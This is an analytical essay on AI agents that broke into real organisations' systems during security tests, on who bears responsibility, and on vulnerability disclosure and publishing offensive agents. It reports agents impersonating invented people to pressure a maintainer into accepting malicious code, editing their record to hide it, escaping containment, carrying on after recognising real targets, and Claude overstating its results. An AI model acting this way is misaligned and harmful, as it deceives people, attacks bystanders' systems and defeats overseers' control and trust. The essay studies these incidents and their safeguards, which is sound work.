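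In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then posed as several invented people to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour.

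AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, though it concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and only because people were alert. That finding also leaves out what happened to the maintainer, who had to deal with fictitious colleagues. The Linux maintainers objected to similar treatment in 2021, when Minnesota researchers sent them deliberately flawed patches. Those researchers had at least decided to deceive people and could be asked why, whereas nobody at AISI made that decision.

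AISI had not told the agents to leave real targets alone, because it was not clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. This may have pushed agents towards more extreme methods, as the unsolved tasks seem to have done at OpenAI. The faulty prompt does not explain all the misbehaviour, since agents also misbehaved in runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

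### Why the two rates do not measure the same thing

Anthropic's rate of six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, and AISI's rate of ten in 122 is about 1 in 12. The two organisations counted different things, so the roughly two-thousandfold difference between these rates does not mean that Anthropic's tests were that much safer.

| | Anthropic's July review | AISI's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Runs counted | All those in which a model could have reached the internet | All runs of one evaluation |
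| Internet access | Supposed to be off | On in every run |
| What counted as an incident | Successful entry into an organisation's systems | Any unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, including failed attempts |
| What the models knew of the internet | The prompt ruled it out | They could use it openly |
| Tasks | Many different tests | One hard challenge |

The first row probably matters most. A model with no working connection cannot attack anyone outside, so including such runs lowers the rate but is not evidence of restraint. If, for illustration, only 1,000 of Anthropic's runs had an open connection, the same six intrusions would give a rate of 1 in 167. The July count also left out the runs that the first search missed, one of which contained the January intrusion.

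AISI's figure is high partly because it includes failed attempts. Counting only successful entries into an organisation, as Anthropic did, would probably bring it well below ten runs. The figure also combines models with very different rates of misbehaviour. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44.

Even those smaller figures are uncertain because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. Four of Anthropic's six runs shared a cause, because the fictional company in that exercise had the same name as a real company's website.

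Someone planning a live demonstration would want to know how often an agent with open internet access exceeds clear written limits. The ARTEMIS study is closer to that situation, and none of its agents left the agreed scope. But it involved only a handful of agents, all under constant human supervision.

### Operational failure or a failure of the model

In its July account, Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). The models had instructions to break in and false information about where they were, and Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos similarly treats both Anthropic's and OpenAI's cases mainly as failures of containment, which long-established security practice already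 addresses.

Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model stopped after recognising a real system, whereas its oldest had carried on. It warns that three incidents are not a controlled experiment, but thinks the pattern is consistent with more advanced models responding better.

The critics have good evidence, some of it from Anthropic. The Italian technology company noze argues in *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* that the September assessment contradicts the July explanation. TechSpot quotes Anthropic as later calling the incidents a "failure of operational security" and conceding that its models are not "perfectly aligned". The two diagnoses are compatible, because an open connection explains how Opus 4.7 could reach a real company but not why it continued after recognising that the company was real.

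There is only weak evidence that newer models will stop sooner. The newest model stopped only after it had scanned thousands of targets and broken into a company, and Anthropic agrees that it went too far. Mythos 5, which is newer than Opus 4.7, accounted for most of the misconduct at AISI, where it had identified that it had internet access. OpenAI's most persistent agents ran on a highly capable research model. Newer models may have better judgement, but they are also more capable of carrying out bad decisions.

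Anthropic hopes that a model will stop when it realises its target is real. In a live demonstration, however, the target is real from the start and the tester wants the agent to attack it. The agent would have to tell an authorised real machine from an unauthorised one, such as a supplier's server connected to the target. That judgement is harder, and these incidents barely tested it.

Better engineering can make containment depend less on the model's judgement. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT made its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. It now requires monitoring of the models' written reasoning in such tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. AISI concludes that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing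 not to test its boundaries". It is adding finer controls on which parts of the internet an agent can reach, and monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

Measures to confine an agent work best on the tester's own machines. A tester can restrict an agent to a single company's address, but once the agent is inside, the company's network connections largely determine where it can go next. An owner who has consented to the test can watch those connections and close some of them beforehand. A tester working without consent cannot ask for this and so has less control over where the agent goes.

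### Intention, foreseen risk and negligence

CodeWall meant to enter McKinsey's database, whatever its reasons. Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI are less blameworthy because they did not mean to enter anyone's systems. But people can also be to blame for going ahead despite a risk they foresee, or for negligence, which usually means failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed.

Anthropic's case looks like negligence. Neither it nor Irregular knew that the connection was open, and Anthropic accepts that testing the connections beforehand or watching the logs would have helped reveal it. AISI, by contrast, knew that its agents were online and had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. It admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

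OpenAI's responsibility is harder to judge. It had tested its isolation and expected it to hold, which counts in its favour. But it was testing the models because it suspected they were good at breaking into systems, and some of its staff had already seen them escape their isolation. California's complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state has the advantage of hindsight, but running a dangerous test responsibly includes passing on such warnings, so a company should not escape blame merely because the staff who restarted the tests had not seen the warning themselves.

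After these disclosures, anyone who runs a capable agent against a live system can foresee such an escape. The mistake was negligent in July, but a vendor that repeated it in December would be much closer to knowingly taking the risk.

The legal consequences of this are unsettled. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins says that the offence is to "knowingly hack a website", and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has a similar requirement. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit law group, is testing the point in a civil suit in California. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", that is, by choosing not to find out.

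The group also relies on a California law in force since January. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the law's rule that a defendant who developed or used an AI cannot argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule removes one defence but does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" and complains that the state's separate action singles it out for a problem every major laboratory faces.

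An unclear instruction does not excuse the operator either. Suppose a demolition firm tells its crew that every house on a street is empty when a family is living in one. The crew may have an excuse if they start work in good faith, but the firm that misinformed them does not. Anthropic told its models that there was no internet and set no limits on where they could search for the hidden text. It thinks a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. If so, a few sentences might have spared three organisations an intrusion, and omitting such an easy precaution makes the operator more at fault.

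A clear instruction would not be a complete defence, because an agent can recognise the limits of its task and go on regardless, as the OpenAI agent did. An operator therefore needs a barrier as well. Victims should not have to wait while an operator and its supplier work out which of them made the mistake. Anthropic takes a reasonable approach by making its repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

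### What the operators owed the victims

A person who enters someone's system by accident owes the owner at least prompt notice, help with repairs, compensation and an honest account of what happened. The operators mostly notified the owners soon after discovering the intrusions, but they discovered some of them very late.

| Incident | Activity began | Operator discovered it | Operator gave notice |
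|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three | April at the earliest | 24 July | 27 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August or early September | By 9 September |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | Before it published on 4 August |

An organisation in the first incidents may have had stolen credentials in circulation for months without knowing that it should replace them. A duty to warn victims promptly does little good if nobody is watching the test, so it implies a duty to monitor. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, but for five days it did not know whose agents were responsible or what they were trying to do. The whole company faced the uncertainty that Spafford described in 1992.

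Notifying an organisation also does not inform everyone affected. If the several hundred rows in the first company's database describe customers, or if OpenAI's agents read employees' addresses, as California alleges, those people have their own claim to be told.

Anthropic worked on repairs with the two organisations it had reached and warned the registry that had hosted the malicious package. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's investigation and gave Hugging Face access to restricted models for defence. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there. OpenAI said that no customer data was affected, but it was referring to its own customers, not Hugging Face's.

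Compensation has received much less attention. Neither company's main public account mentions paying a victim. In late July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build defences against such attacks, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. This would contribute to everyone's security more than it would compensate Hugging Face, and the sum is hard to assess without knowing the company's losses. The duty to compensate is easier to establish. The Minnesota shipowner had to pay for the damaged dock even though his crew had acted rightly, so a company whose agents had no good reason to be in someone else's system should at least pay for the damage they did there.

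Delangue also asked for the full details of the attack. Other AI executives wanted them too (Fortune, 2026), and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a similar demand from 15 American states. OpenAI published a technical report in August, alongside a separate investigation by two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. California nevertheless alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted documents. Anthropic held back most of its transcripts to protect the organisations concerned, but it has given METR wide access to its records and staff for an independent investigation.

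Withholding some details of an intrusion from the public is defensible, because a complete account can help someone repeat it. That reason does not apply to the victim, who needs the details to make repairs, or to an investigator bound by confidentiality. People also become more suspicious when the operator alone decides what to disclose. Hutchins, for example, thought OpenAI's first announcement was publicity.

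### The European Commission and the research exemption

The European Commission may be the first regulator to decide whether accidents of this kind break a law written for AI. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks their models pose, and the Commission has been able to enforce it against them since 2 August 2026, shortly after the incidents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was looking into both OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Office asked, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments that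 the models cannot break out of.

Formal investigations could begin in December or January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It also wants to know whether the agents entered any organisations based in the EU. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

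The obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, which some lawyers argue covers these incidents because they all happened during testing. That argument seems to fit OpenAI's case fairly well, since the model mainly responsible was a prototype the company never planned to release. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

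An exemption for research makes sense while the research stays in the laboratory, where a strict rule could prevent the tests that reveal a dangerous model. That reason no longer applies when an agent enters the systems of a company that took no part in the research. The lawyers may still be right that the wording of the Act does not allow the Commission to limit the exemption to laboratory work.

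The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July, has a similar gap. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models and to report certain grave events, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the duty to report applies only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The sponsors drafted the bill before the Hugging Face intrusion was disclosed. They cited the intrusion as a reason for the bill, but the draft might not have required OpenAI to report it.

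Neither measure would do much about deliberate demonstrations, because both are aimed at the companies that develop the most powerful models, and a start-up like CodeWall can break into a famous company very cheaply. The main legal limit on such a vendor is still the ordinary laws on unauthorised access.

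## Whether publishing exploits and agents helps defenders more than attackers

Laws on unauthorised access limit how a tester gets into a system, but they mostly don't limit what the tester publishes afterwards. A demonstration has to be publicised to persuade anyone, so most end in an article, a conference talk or a release of code. Even someone who tests only their own machines can do a great deal of harm through what they publish.

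The harm from publishing an attack depends largely on how many other systems it works on. CodeWall published its article about Lilli, McKinsey's chatbot, a week after McKinsey had closed the entry points. No other company runs Lilli, so criminals had little direct use for the details. An exploit for Windows or Linux works on every machine whose owner has not yet installed the fix, and an autonomous agent may work against systems its author has never heard of.

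### The dispute between Culp and Schneier

In the year before October 2001, computer worms such as Code Red and Nimda did billions of dollars of damage. Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's Security Response Center, condemned the worms' writers but thought that security researchers had helped them. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) points out that every worm exploited a flaw for which somebody had already published step-by-step instructions. Some worms reused the published code and file names.

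Supporters of publishing instructions for exploiting flaws believed that it helped administrators protect their systems, alarmed them into acting and put pressure on software makers. Culp disputed all three claims. He argued that administrators need the fix, not the attack instructions, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. He also argued that the instructions had not alarmed many people into acting, since few had installed the fixes before the worms struck, though some had been available for as much as a year. And he said software makers would become less open about flaws if openness always led to attacks.

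Culp wanted researchers to tell the maker first, wait for a fix, and then publish which products were affected, what an attacker could do and how users could protect themselves. He accepted that skilled criminals would still write worms, but he thought novices would find it harder.

In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001), the security writer Bruce Schneier accused Microsoft of leading a campaign to restrict information about vulnerabilities. He made an economic case for disclosure in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), arguing that a flaw mostly hurts the people who use the software, so the company that makes it treats the flaw as a public relations problem and spends money on it only when the publicity is bad enough.

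According to Schneier, researchers at first reported flaws privately, and companies ignored them or threatened to sue. Researchers then announced that flaws existed without giving details, and companies called the flaws "theoretical". Companies started fixing them only when researchers published the full details. Schneier accepts that giving companies a head start is a good idea, but he thinks it works only because they know publication will follow.

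Culp and Schneier were partly describing different failures. The worms hit people who had not installed an available fix, while the companies Schneier described had not fixed flaws that were reported to them. Publishing an exploit can embarrass a company into fixing a flaw, but it does little for a small business that never reads security news. Culp's evidence shows that the worms' creators used the published code, but not that they would have failed without it. His employer also had an obvious interest in less public reporting of flaws.

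Researchers have interests too, and someone who sells security products gains from a frightening announcement whether or not it makes anyone safer. In the 2007 debate, the security expert Marcus Ranum argued against Schneier. According to a notice on a security mailing list, *seeking comments on disclosure articles* (2007), he called disclosure a marketing ploy that had created a "grey-market economy in exploits".

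### Deadlines as a compromise

Most of the field settled on coordinated disclosure, and a deadline provides the threat of publication that Schneier thought it needed. Project Zero (2019) recalls that Google's researchers first worked without deadlines for over a decade, letting vendors decide when to publish. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came.

Project Zero, which Google set up in 2014, published each flaw after 90 days whether or not the maker had fixed it. By July 2025 it had handled 2,131 flaws under this rule and published only 95 of them without a fix. One company responded 40% faster over seven years. The deadline may not explain all of that improvement, because other things also changed in those years, such as automatic updates. Project Zero also concedes that some makers fixed the flaws it reported before those reported by others, which would make its record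 overstate the policy's effect on security as a whole.

From 2021 Project Zero waited up to 30 days after a fix before publishing the details, so that users had time to install it. But users often depend on a chain of companies. If a chip maker repairs a driver, people remain exposed until their phone's manufacturer puts the repair into an update. Willis (2025) calls the first part of this delay the "upstream patch gap" and announces that Project Zero will try to shorten it by publishing, within about a week of each report, which company received it, for which product and on what date. The phone manufacturer then knows to ask the chip maker about the coming fix.

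Tim Willis of Google Project Zero called its Reporting Transparency trial "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", because it gave no technical details. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the trial. It was still running in November 2026, when Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed new reports to Apple by product area.

### What the measurements show

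In 2010, the economist Ashish Arora and his colleagues published the best-known study of whether publicity speeds up fixes. They used records from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, and from the website SecurityFocus. They estimated that, at any given moment, disclosure raised the chance of a maker fixing an outstanding flaw nearly two and a half times.

The result is less certain than it sounds, because nobody assigned flaws to secrecy or publicity at random. Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted figures from 2001 to 2003 that Arora's team had made available, and the curve seemed to contradict the popular belief that publicity pushes software makers to fix flaws faster. But a simple plot can mislead. If finders keep the worst flaws private and makers fix the worst flaws first, private reports can lead to faster fixes even if publicity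 helps. The team's estimate is a better guide than the plot because they tried to adjust for severity and other differences between flaws.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared attacks on flaws that finders had published immediately with attacks on flaws that finders had first reported privately. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to their summary on the LSE's business blog. After immediate publication, attacks began sooner and spread more widely among the firms, but they also ended sooner. The total number of attacks was about the same as after private reporting.

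Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham think that attackers gave up earlier because defenders had protected themselves earlier, but they do not conclude that either method is better. An alert records an attempted break-in, whether or not it succeeds. Attempts probably succeed more often in the first days, when few people have a fix, so the same number of attempts could do more damage under full disclosure. Firms with intrusion detection are also better protected than most, and Mitra and Ransbotham warn that poorer and less sophisticated people may suffer more of the harm.

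Releasing an exploit before a fix exists looks worse than releasing it afterward. Kenna Security, which sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first, studied 473 exploited vulnerabilities with the Cyentia Institute. According to their press release, carried by TMCnet (2020), such early releases did not create a sense of urgency among companies to fix the flaws. The sample included only exploited flaws, so it would have missed any case in which an early release led to a quick fix and no attack.

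More recent data show attackers moving faster. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, put the average time between a fix and the first known attack at 63 days for 2018 and 2019 and five days for 2023. The 2023 average excludes 15 extreme cases and would be 47 days with them, so the trend is probably real but less dramatic than the headline figures suggest. VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, found that in 2025 attackers were using nearly 29% of these flaws on or before the day they were officially published. In those cases, publication cannot have caused the first attacks, though it may have led to many more.

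### The Exchange code that GitHub removed

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft released fixes for flaws in its Exchange email servers. Hackers were already using the flaws in the attacks that led to the FBI's court-approved clean-up. On 10 March a Vietnamese researcher, Nguyen Jang, posted exploit code for the flaws on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. GitHub took it down within hours, explaining that attackers were exploiting the flaws.

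Dave Kennedy, founder of the security company TrustedSec, objected when GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed Jang's exploit code for Microsoft Exchange even though the flaw already had a fix. Marcus Hutchins pointed out that more than 50,000 servers still lacked the fix and called the release reckless. At least ten hacking groups were already breaking into Exchange servers, and Jang's code needed some repair before it worked, so it mainly helped people who could repair an exploit but not write one.

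Schneier's main reason for publishing no longer applied by then, because Microsoft had issued the fix. Owners could still have used the code to test their own servers, but Microsoft had also released a script that looked for signs of an attack without carrying one out. Culp had recommended this kind of harmless diagnostic tool in 2001. There was therefore a good case for waiting a few weeks. The objection to GitHub's role is that it enforced the wait while having a stake in the decision.

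GitHub rewrote its rules that June after asking for public comments. It now explicitly allows exploits and other tools that both attackers and defenders use. If attackers are using GitHub itself to deliver code in an ongoing attack, GitHub may restrict that code, usually by making people log in to see it, and the person who posted it can appeal. Under these rules, Jang's code would probably have stayed up unless attackers were fetching it directly from the site.

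### Copy Fail

A similar dispute in 2026 involved a Linux flaw found by Xint, an AI-powered testing product sold by the security company Theori. The flaw, which Theori named Copy Fail, let an ordinary user of a Linux machine take complete control of it. According to CyberScoop, Theori warned that it affected every mainstream version of the Linux kernel since 2017. The flaw was especially serious on servers that many customers share.

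Theori reported Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel, to the kernel's security team on 23 March. According to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*, developers added a fix to the kernel's public code on 1 April and Theori announced the flaw on 29 April. A reliable exploit was public within a day of the announcement. Within days, the US government had added Copy Fail to its list of flaws that attackers are known to be using.

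People disagreed about whether users had a chance to protect themselves. Most people get the Linux kernel through a distribution, a package of Linux software whose maintainers have to adopt each fix and pass it on. CyberScoop reports that the major distributions had shipped the fix before the announcement. Critics in the Linux community complained that distributions had not yet shipped it, and that nobody had warned the maintainers through the private mailing list for this purpose. The kernel team leaves that warning to whoever finds the flaw.

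Theori can say in its defence that it waited 37 days, and that for the last four weeks anyone could have read the fix and worked out the flaw. That is a fair point about skilled attackers, but publishing the exploit also gave it to people who could not have written one. Emailing the distributions' list would have taken Theori almost no effort. This was the upstream gap that Willis had described, and only Theori knew both how serious the flaw was and when the exploit would appear.

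Theori also had little need to publish working code to prove what Xint could do. The kernel developers had accepted the report and fixed the flaw, which is better evidence than an exploit that most readers cannot judge. Theori gave the flaw a brand name and its own website, and CyberScoop found the write-up boastful and short on technical detail. This fits the pattern Ranum described. Theori did not have to break into anyone's system for Copy Fail, so a rule about consent would not have applied, but publishing it may well have endangered more people than CodeWall's break-ins did.

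### How AI weakens the case for waiting

Attackers have long studied security fixes to find the flaws they repair. In a 2006 study using decoy computers, Arora and two colleagues found that fixing a previously unknown flaw set off a burst of attacks. AI makes this work much faster. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports researcher Himanshu Anand's argument that the 90-day disclosure model no longer works, partly because the person who finds a flaw can no longer expect to be the only one. Silvanovich (2026) writes in Project Zero's *Policy and Disclosure* that treating the time from fix to exploit as zero is now a "reasonable, though imperfect" model.

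An attacker may not even need the fix to find the flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found an unpublished flaw when he knew only roughly what it concerned. This casts doubt on several older positions, including Culp's view that it was safe to announce which product was affected and what an attacker could do with the flaw, and Project Zero's view that naming a product gave an attacker nothing useful. A product's name is still a much weaker clue than a description of the flaw, but attackers can now work out a flaw from less information than before.

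Project Zero also defended publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that its reports usually covered only one part of an exploit chain, and that anyone able to build the rest could have found flaws of their own. This argument assumed that building the rest took rare skill. If an AI agent can do much of that work, a published report helps far more people carry out attacks.

The same change makes it riskier to keep a flaw secret for long. In 2017, researchers' estimates of the chance that someone else would find the same flaw within a year ranged from about 6% to 20%. The table shows what happens if that chance rises from 10% a year to a hypothetical 10% a week.

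| Chance that an attacker finds the flaw | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 1% | 3% |
| 10% a week | 36% | 74% |

At the old rate, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 lowers the risk by only two percentage points, which would hardly justify rushing the maker. At the higher rate, it lowers the risk by 38 points, provided the maker can produce a fix in 30 days. If the maker cannot, publication reveals the flaw to everyone before a fix exists.

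### The new deadlines

Project Zero replaced its rule on 13 November 2026. It will now publish every flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, and will no longer allow extra time for users to install a fix. The deadline is 90 days for now, and will fall to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. The table counts days from the report and omits the exceptions, such as flaws already under attack.

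| When the fix comes out | Details public under the old rule | At 90 days | At 60 days | At 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 50 | Day 80 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 85 | Day 115 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Never | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

The first stage keeps the details private for longer than before if a maker works quickly, unless the maker asks for earlier publication. The 2028 stage is more severe, because a maker that needed 50 days to fix a flaw would leave its users exposed for 20 days after the flaw was published. Natalie Silvanovich explains that Project Zero phased in the change because makers warned that a sudden cut would harm users. Some makers might also give up on meeting the deadline, or fix the flaws Project Zero reports before more serious ones.

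AI companies now find so many flaws that their disclosure rules matter as much as Project Zero's. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) announced an "intentionally developer-friendly" approach with no fixed timeline, because complex flaws may need more time and closer collaboration. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) normally requires the maker's explicit consent before publication, unless attackers are already using the flaw, the maker does not respond or act with proper diligence, or the public interest requires publication. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI added a five-stage plan for handling AI-found flaws, under which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

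Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), by contrast, cuts the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. The company says different models increasingly find the same flaws. It will allow more time where a quick repair is impossible, as in critical infrastructure. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also restricts the company's research on closed-source software to cases where it has authorisation, a condition CodeWall's critics would like other vendors to adopt.

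Project Zero and Anthropic agree about the danger but disagree about how soon after a fix to publish full technical details. Anthropic will still wait 30 days, while Project Zero thinks such a delay creates a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero is right that the delay keeps little secret from an attacker who uses AI to read every new fix. But Britain's NCSC found that the AI-assisted attackers it saw this autumn were not exploiting new weaknesses, which suggests that many attackers still use easier methods. While that remains true, a short wait protects some people who are slow to update, though it would protect hardly anyone if attackers routinely read new fixes.

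OpenAI's disclosure policy is the most lenient toward maintainers and puts the least pressure on them to fix flaws. OpenAI can publish without their consent, but the policy doesn't set the clear deadline that Project Zero found so effective.

### Reports that outrun the people who fix software

When Schneier argued for pressure, he assumed that the company could fix its software but preferred not to spend the money. Much of the world's software, however, depends on volunteers who want to fix flaws but lack the time. The cURL project, for example, ended its bounties when AI-generated reports swamped its maintainers.

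The maintainers first tried using special submission forms, detecting AI-written text, and checking reporters' reputations, but Happe and colleagues report that none of these worked well enough. Ending the payments did not reduce the number of reports either. The reports are now better but still a burden, because the maintainers can't responsibly ignore a correct one. The maintainers have since begun using AI tools themselves.

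Anthropic's figures show the same problem on a larger scale. In May 2026 the company had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of fixes for 97. By 2 November, according to Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026), it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629. The share with a known fix had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had tripled to about 4,450. Some of those reports are recent, and Anthropic may not hear of every fix. Others may be mistaken or concern flaws that a maintainer reasonably decides to leave. But outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, so most of the backlog is probably real.

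A deadline for publishing flaws works poorly here. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic has let serious flaws pass its old 90-day limit without publishing them, and has now given those projects another 30 days. Publishing after that will expose the users of projects that had too few people to fix the flaws in time, but if Anthropic keeps granting extensions, software makers who could act will stop taking the deadline seriously.

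Anthropic's other measures are more promising because they reduce maintainers' work. It tries to send a proposed fix with each report, agrees on a pace with a project before sending many reports, and scans some critical open-source software for free. A vendor that wants to demonstrate its agent on such software could do the same. Finding a flaw and supplying a good fix would also show more skill than finding the flaw alone.

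### Why an agent is harder to publish responsibly than an exploit

These rules all deal with flaws in particular products, but many demonstrations end with the release of an agent. Happe and colleagues think only agents combine three properties: varied behaviour, open-ended effects and unskilled users. The table compares an agent with two older tools on each property.

| Tool | Behaviour | Impact | Users |
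|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer, which feeds a program unusual input to make it fail | Nobody knows what it will find | It produces only a list of findings | Few, because it needs costly infrastructure |
| Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits | It uses a fixed set of methods | The operator chooses the target | Many |
| AI agent | It varies from run to run | It depends on what the agent decides to do | Many, with little training |

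Someone who writes an exploit for one flaw can tell the product's maker about it and hold the code back until a fix is out. An agent's developer gives it general methods and a goal, and no maker can issue a fix for those. Happe and colleagues compare building an agent to teaching a class of students to break into systems, but they still want researchers to report any particular flaw an agent finds.

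It is reasonable to ask anyone who plans to release an offensive agent to first run it on copies of widely used software, report the flaws it finds to each maker, and wait for the repairs. This would remove the easiest targets. Anthropic did something similar when it gave Mozilla and others early access to Claude Mythos Preview.

Even if an agent is safe when released, it would not stay safe for long, because users can replace the model inside it. Happe and colleagues, two of whom built the agent Cochise, report that it improved by a factor of 16 to 25 when researchers gave it models from late 2025 onwards. With a newer model, anyone who had downloaded an agent could find flaws that it had missed with the old one.

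They think it is unfair to blame a toolmaker for a danger nobody could have foreseen when the tool came out. That excuse was plausible in 2023. In the several years since, each new generation of models has made old agents stronger, so anyone who publishes an agent now can foresee that later models will strengthen it too, even if they cannot foresee exactly how.

### Open tools for defenders with little money

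The best reason to publish agents is that many organisations cannot afford a human tester. The cheaper version of ARTEMIS found real flaws for less than a third of what a professional charges. If such an agent is published, a small hospital or charity can download it for free without having to persuade a company to sell it access. Happe and colleagues agree that agents could eventually bring good testing to organisations that have never had it, but they expect attackers to gain more in the short term.

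Their short-term judgement seems right, mainly because an attacker can use a flaw the day it comes to light, while the hospital needs somebody who can tell a real finding from a false one, repair the system without interrupting care and check the result. Anthropic's backlog suggests that finding flaws is no longer the hardest part. The argument does not apply to every defender with little money. The cURL maintainers are volunteers, but they know their own code and can make good use of an agent.

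The effect of a release also depends on what is already available. About half of the papers on offensive agents come with code or prompts, and criminals already use agent software designed for authorised tests. Another agent of ordinary ability would change little for them, so a researcher who publishes one to let others check the work does little harm. Releasing an agent clearly better than anything public is riskier, because criminals could adopt it at once, while most hospitals would need months to benefit.

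A vendor or laboratory can help poor defenders use those stronger agents without releasing the code, by running the agent as a free or cheap service. The service would test only systems that the customer has proved it controls, for instance by placing a token from the vendor on its website. An intruder who already controlled the site could pass that check, so the vendor would also have to verify the customer's identity. The vendor would still decide who qualified, which is the usual complaint against restricted access. But a hospital that cannot employ a tester would probably get more from a service with someone to explain the results than from an agent it had to run itself.

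## Who should certify a capability claim, and how

Unless someone else has checked, a hospital that hires a vendor's testing service has to trust the vendor's claims about what its AI agent can do. Vendors gain from alarming claims because frightened organisations buy security products, so sceptics discount them. A trusted certifier could settle the sceptics' doubts without anyone breaking into a famous company's systems.

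### Alarming claims with little evidence

In a 2025 working paper, researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security attributed 80% of ransomware attacks to AI, based on about 2,800 cases. Kevin Beaumont, Marcus Hutchins and other security researchers objected that the paper offered almost no evidence. It counted nearly every major ransomware group as a user of AI, and included Emotet, malware that had long been inactive. MIT withdrew the paper that autumn. The phrase "AI-driven" was part of the problem, because it could describe a gang that polishes its emails with a chatbot or an attack that an AI carries out alone. The first recorded ransomware attack carried out by an AI alone was JadePuffer, in July 2026.

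In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, and that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. Critics complained that the company had left out the technical traces, such as internet addresses and malicious files, that would let other defenders look for the same attackers and confirm the story. Readers at the time therefore had little evidence beyond the word of a company that sells AI, though Anthropic may have had good reasons for the omission, and the attacks of 2026 have made its account easier to believe. Anthropic also conceded that Claude had often overstated its results, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so an agent's own report of success is weak evidence too.

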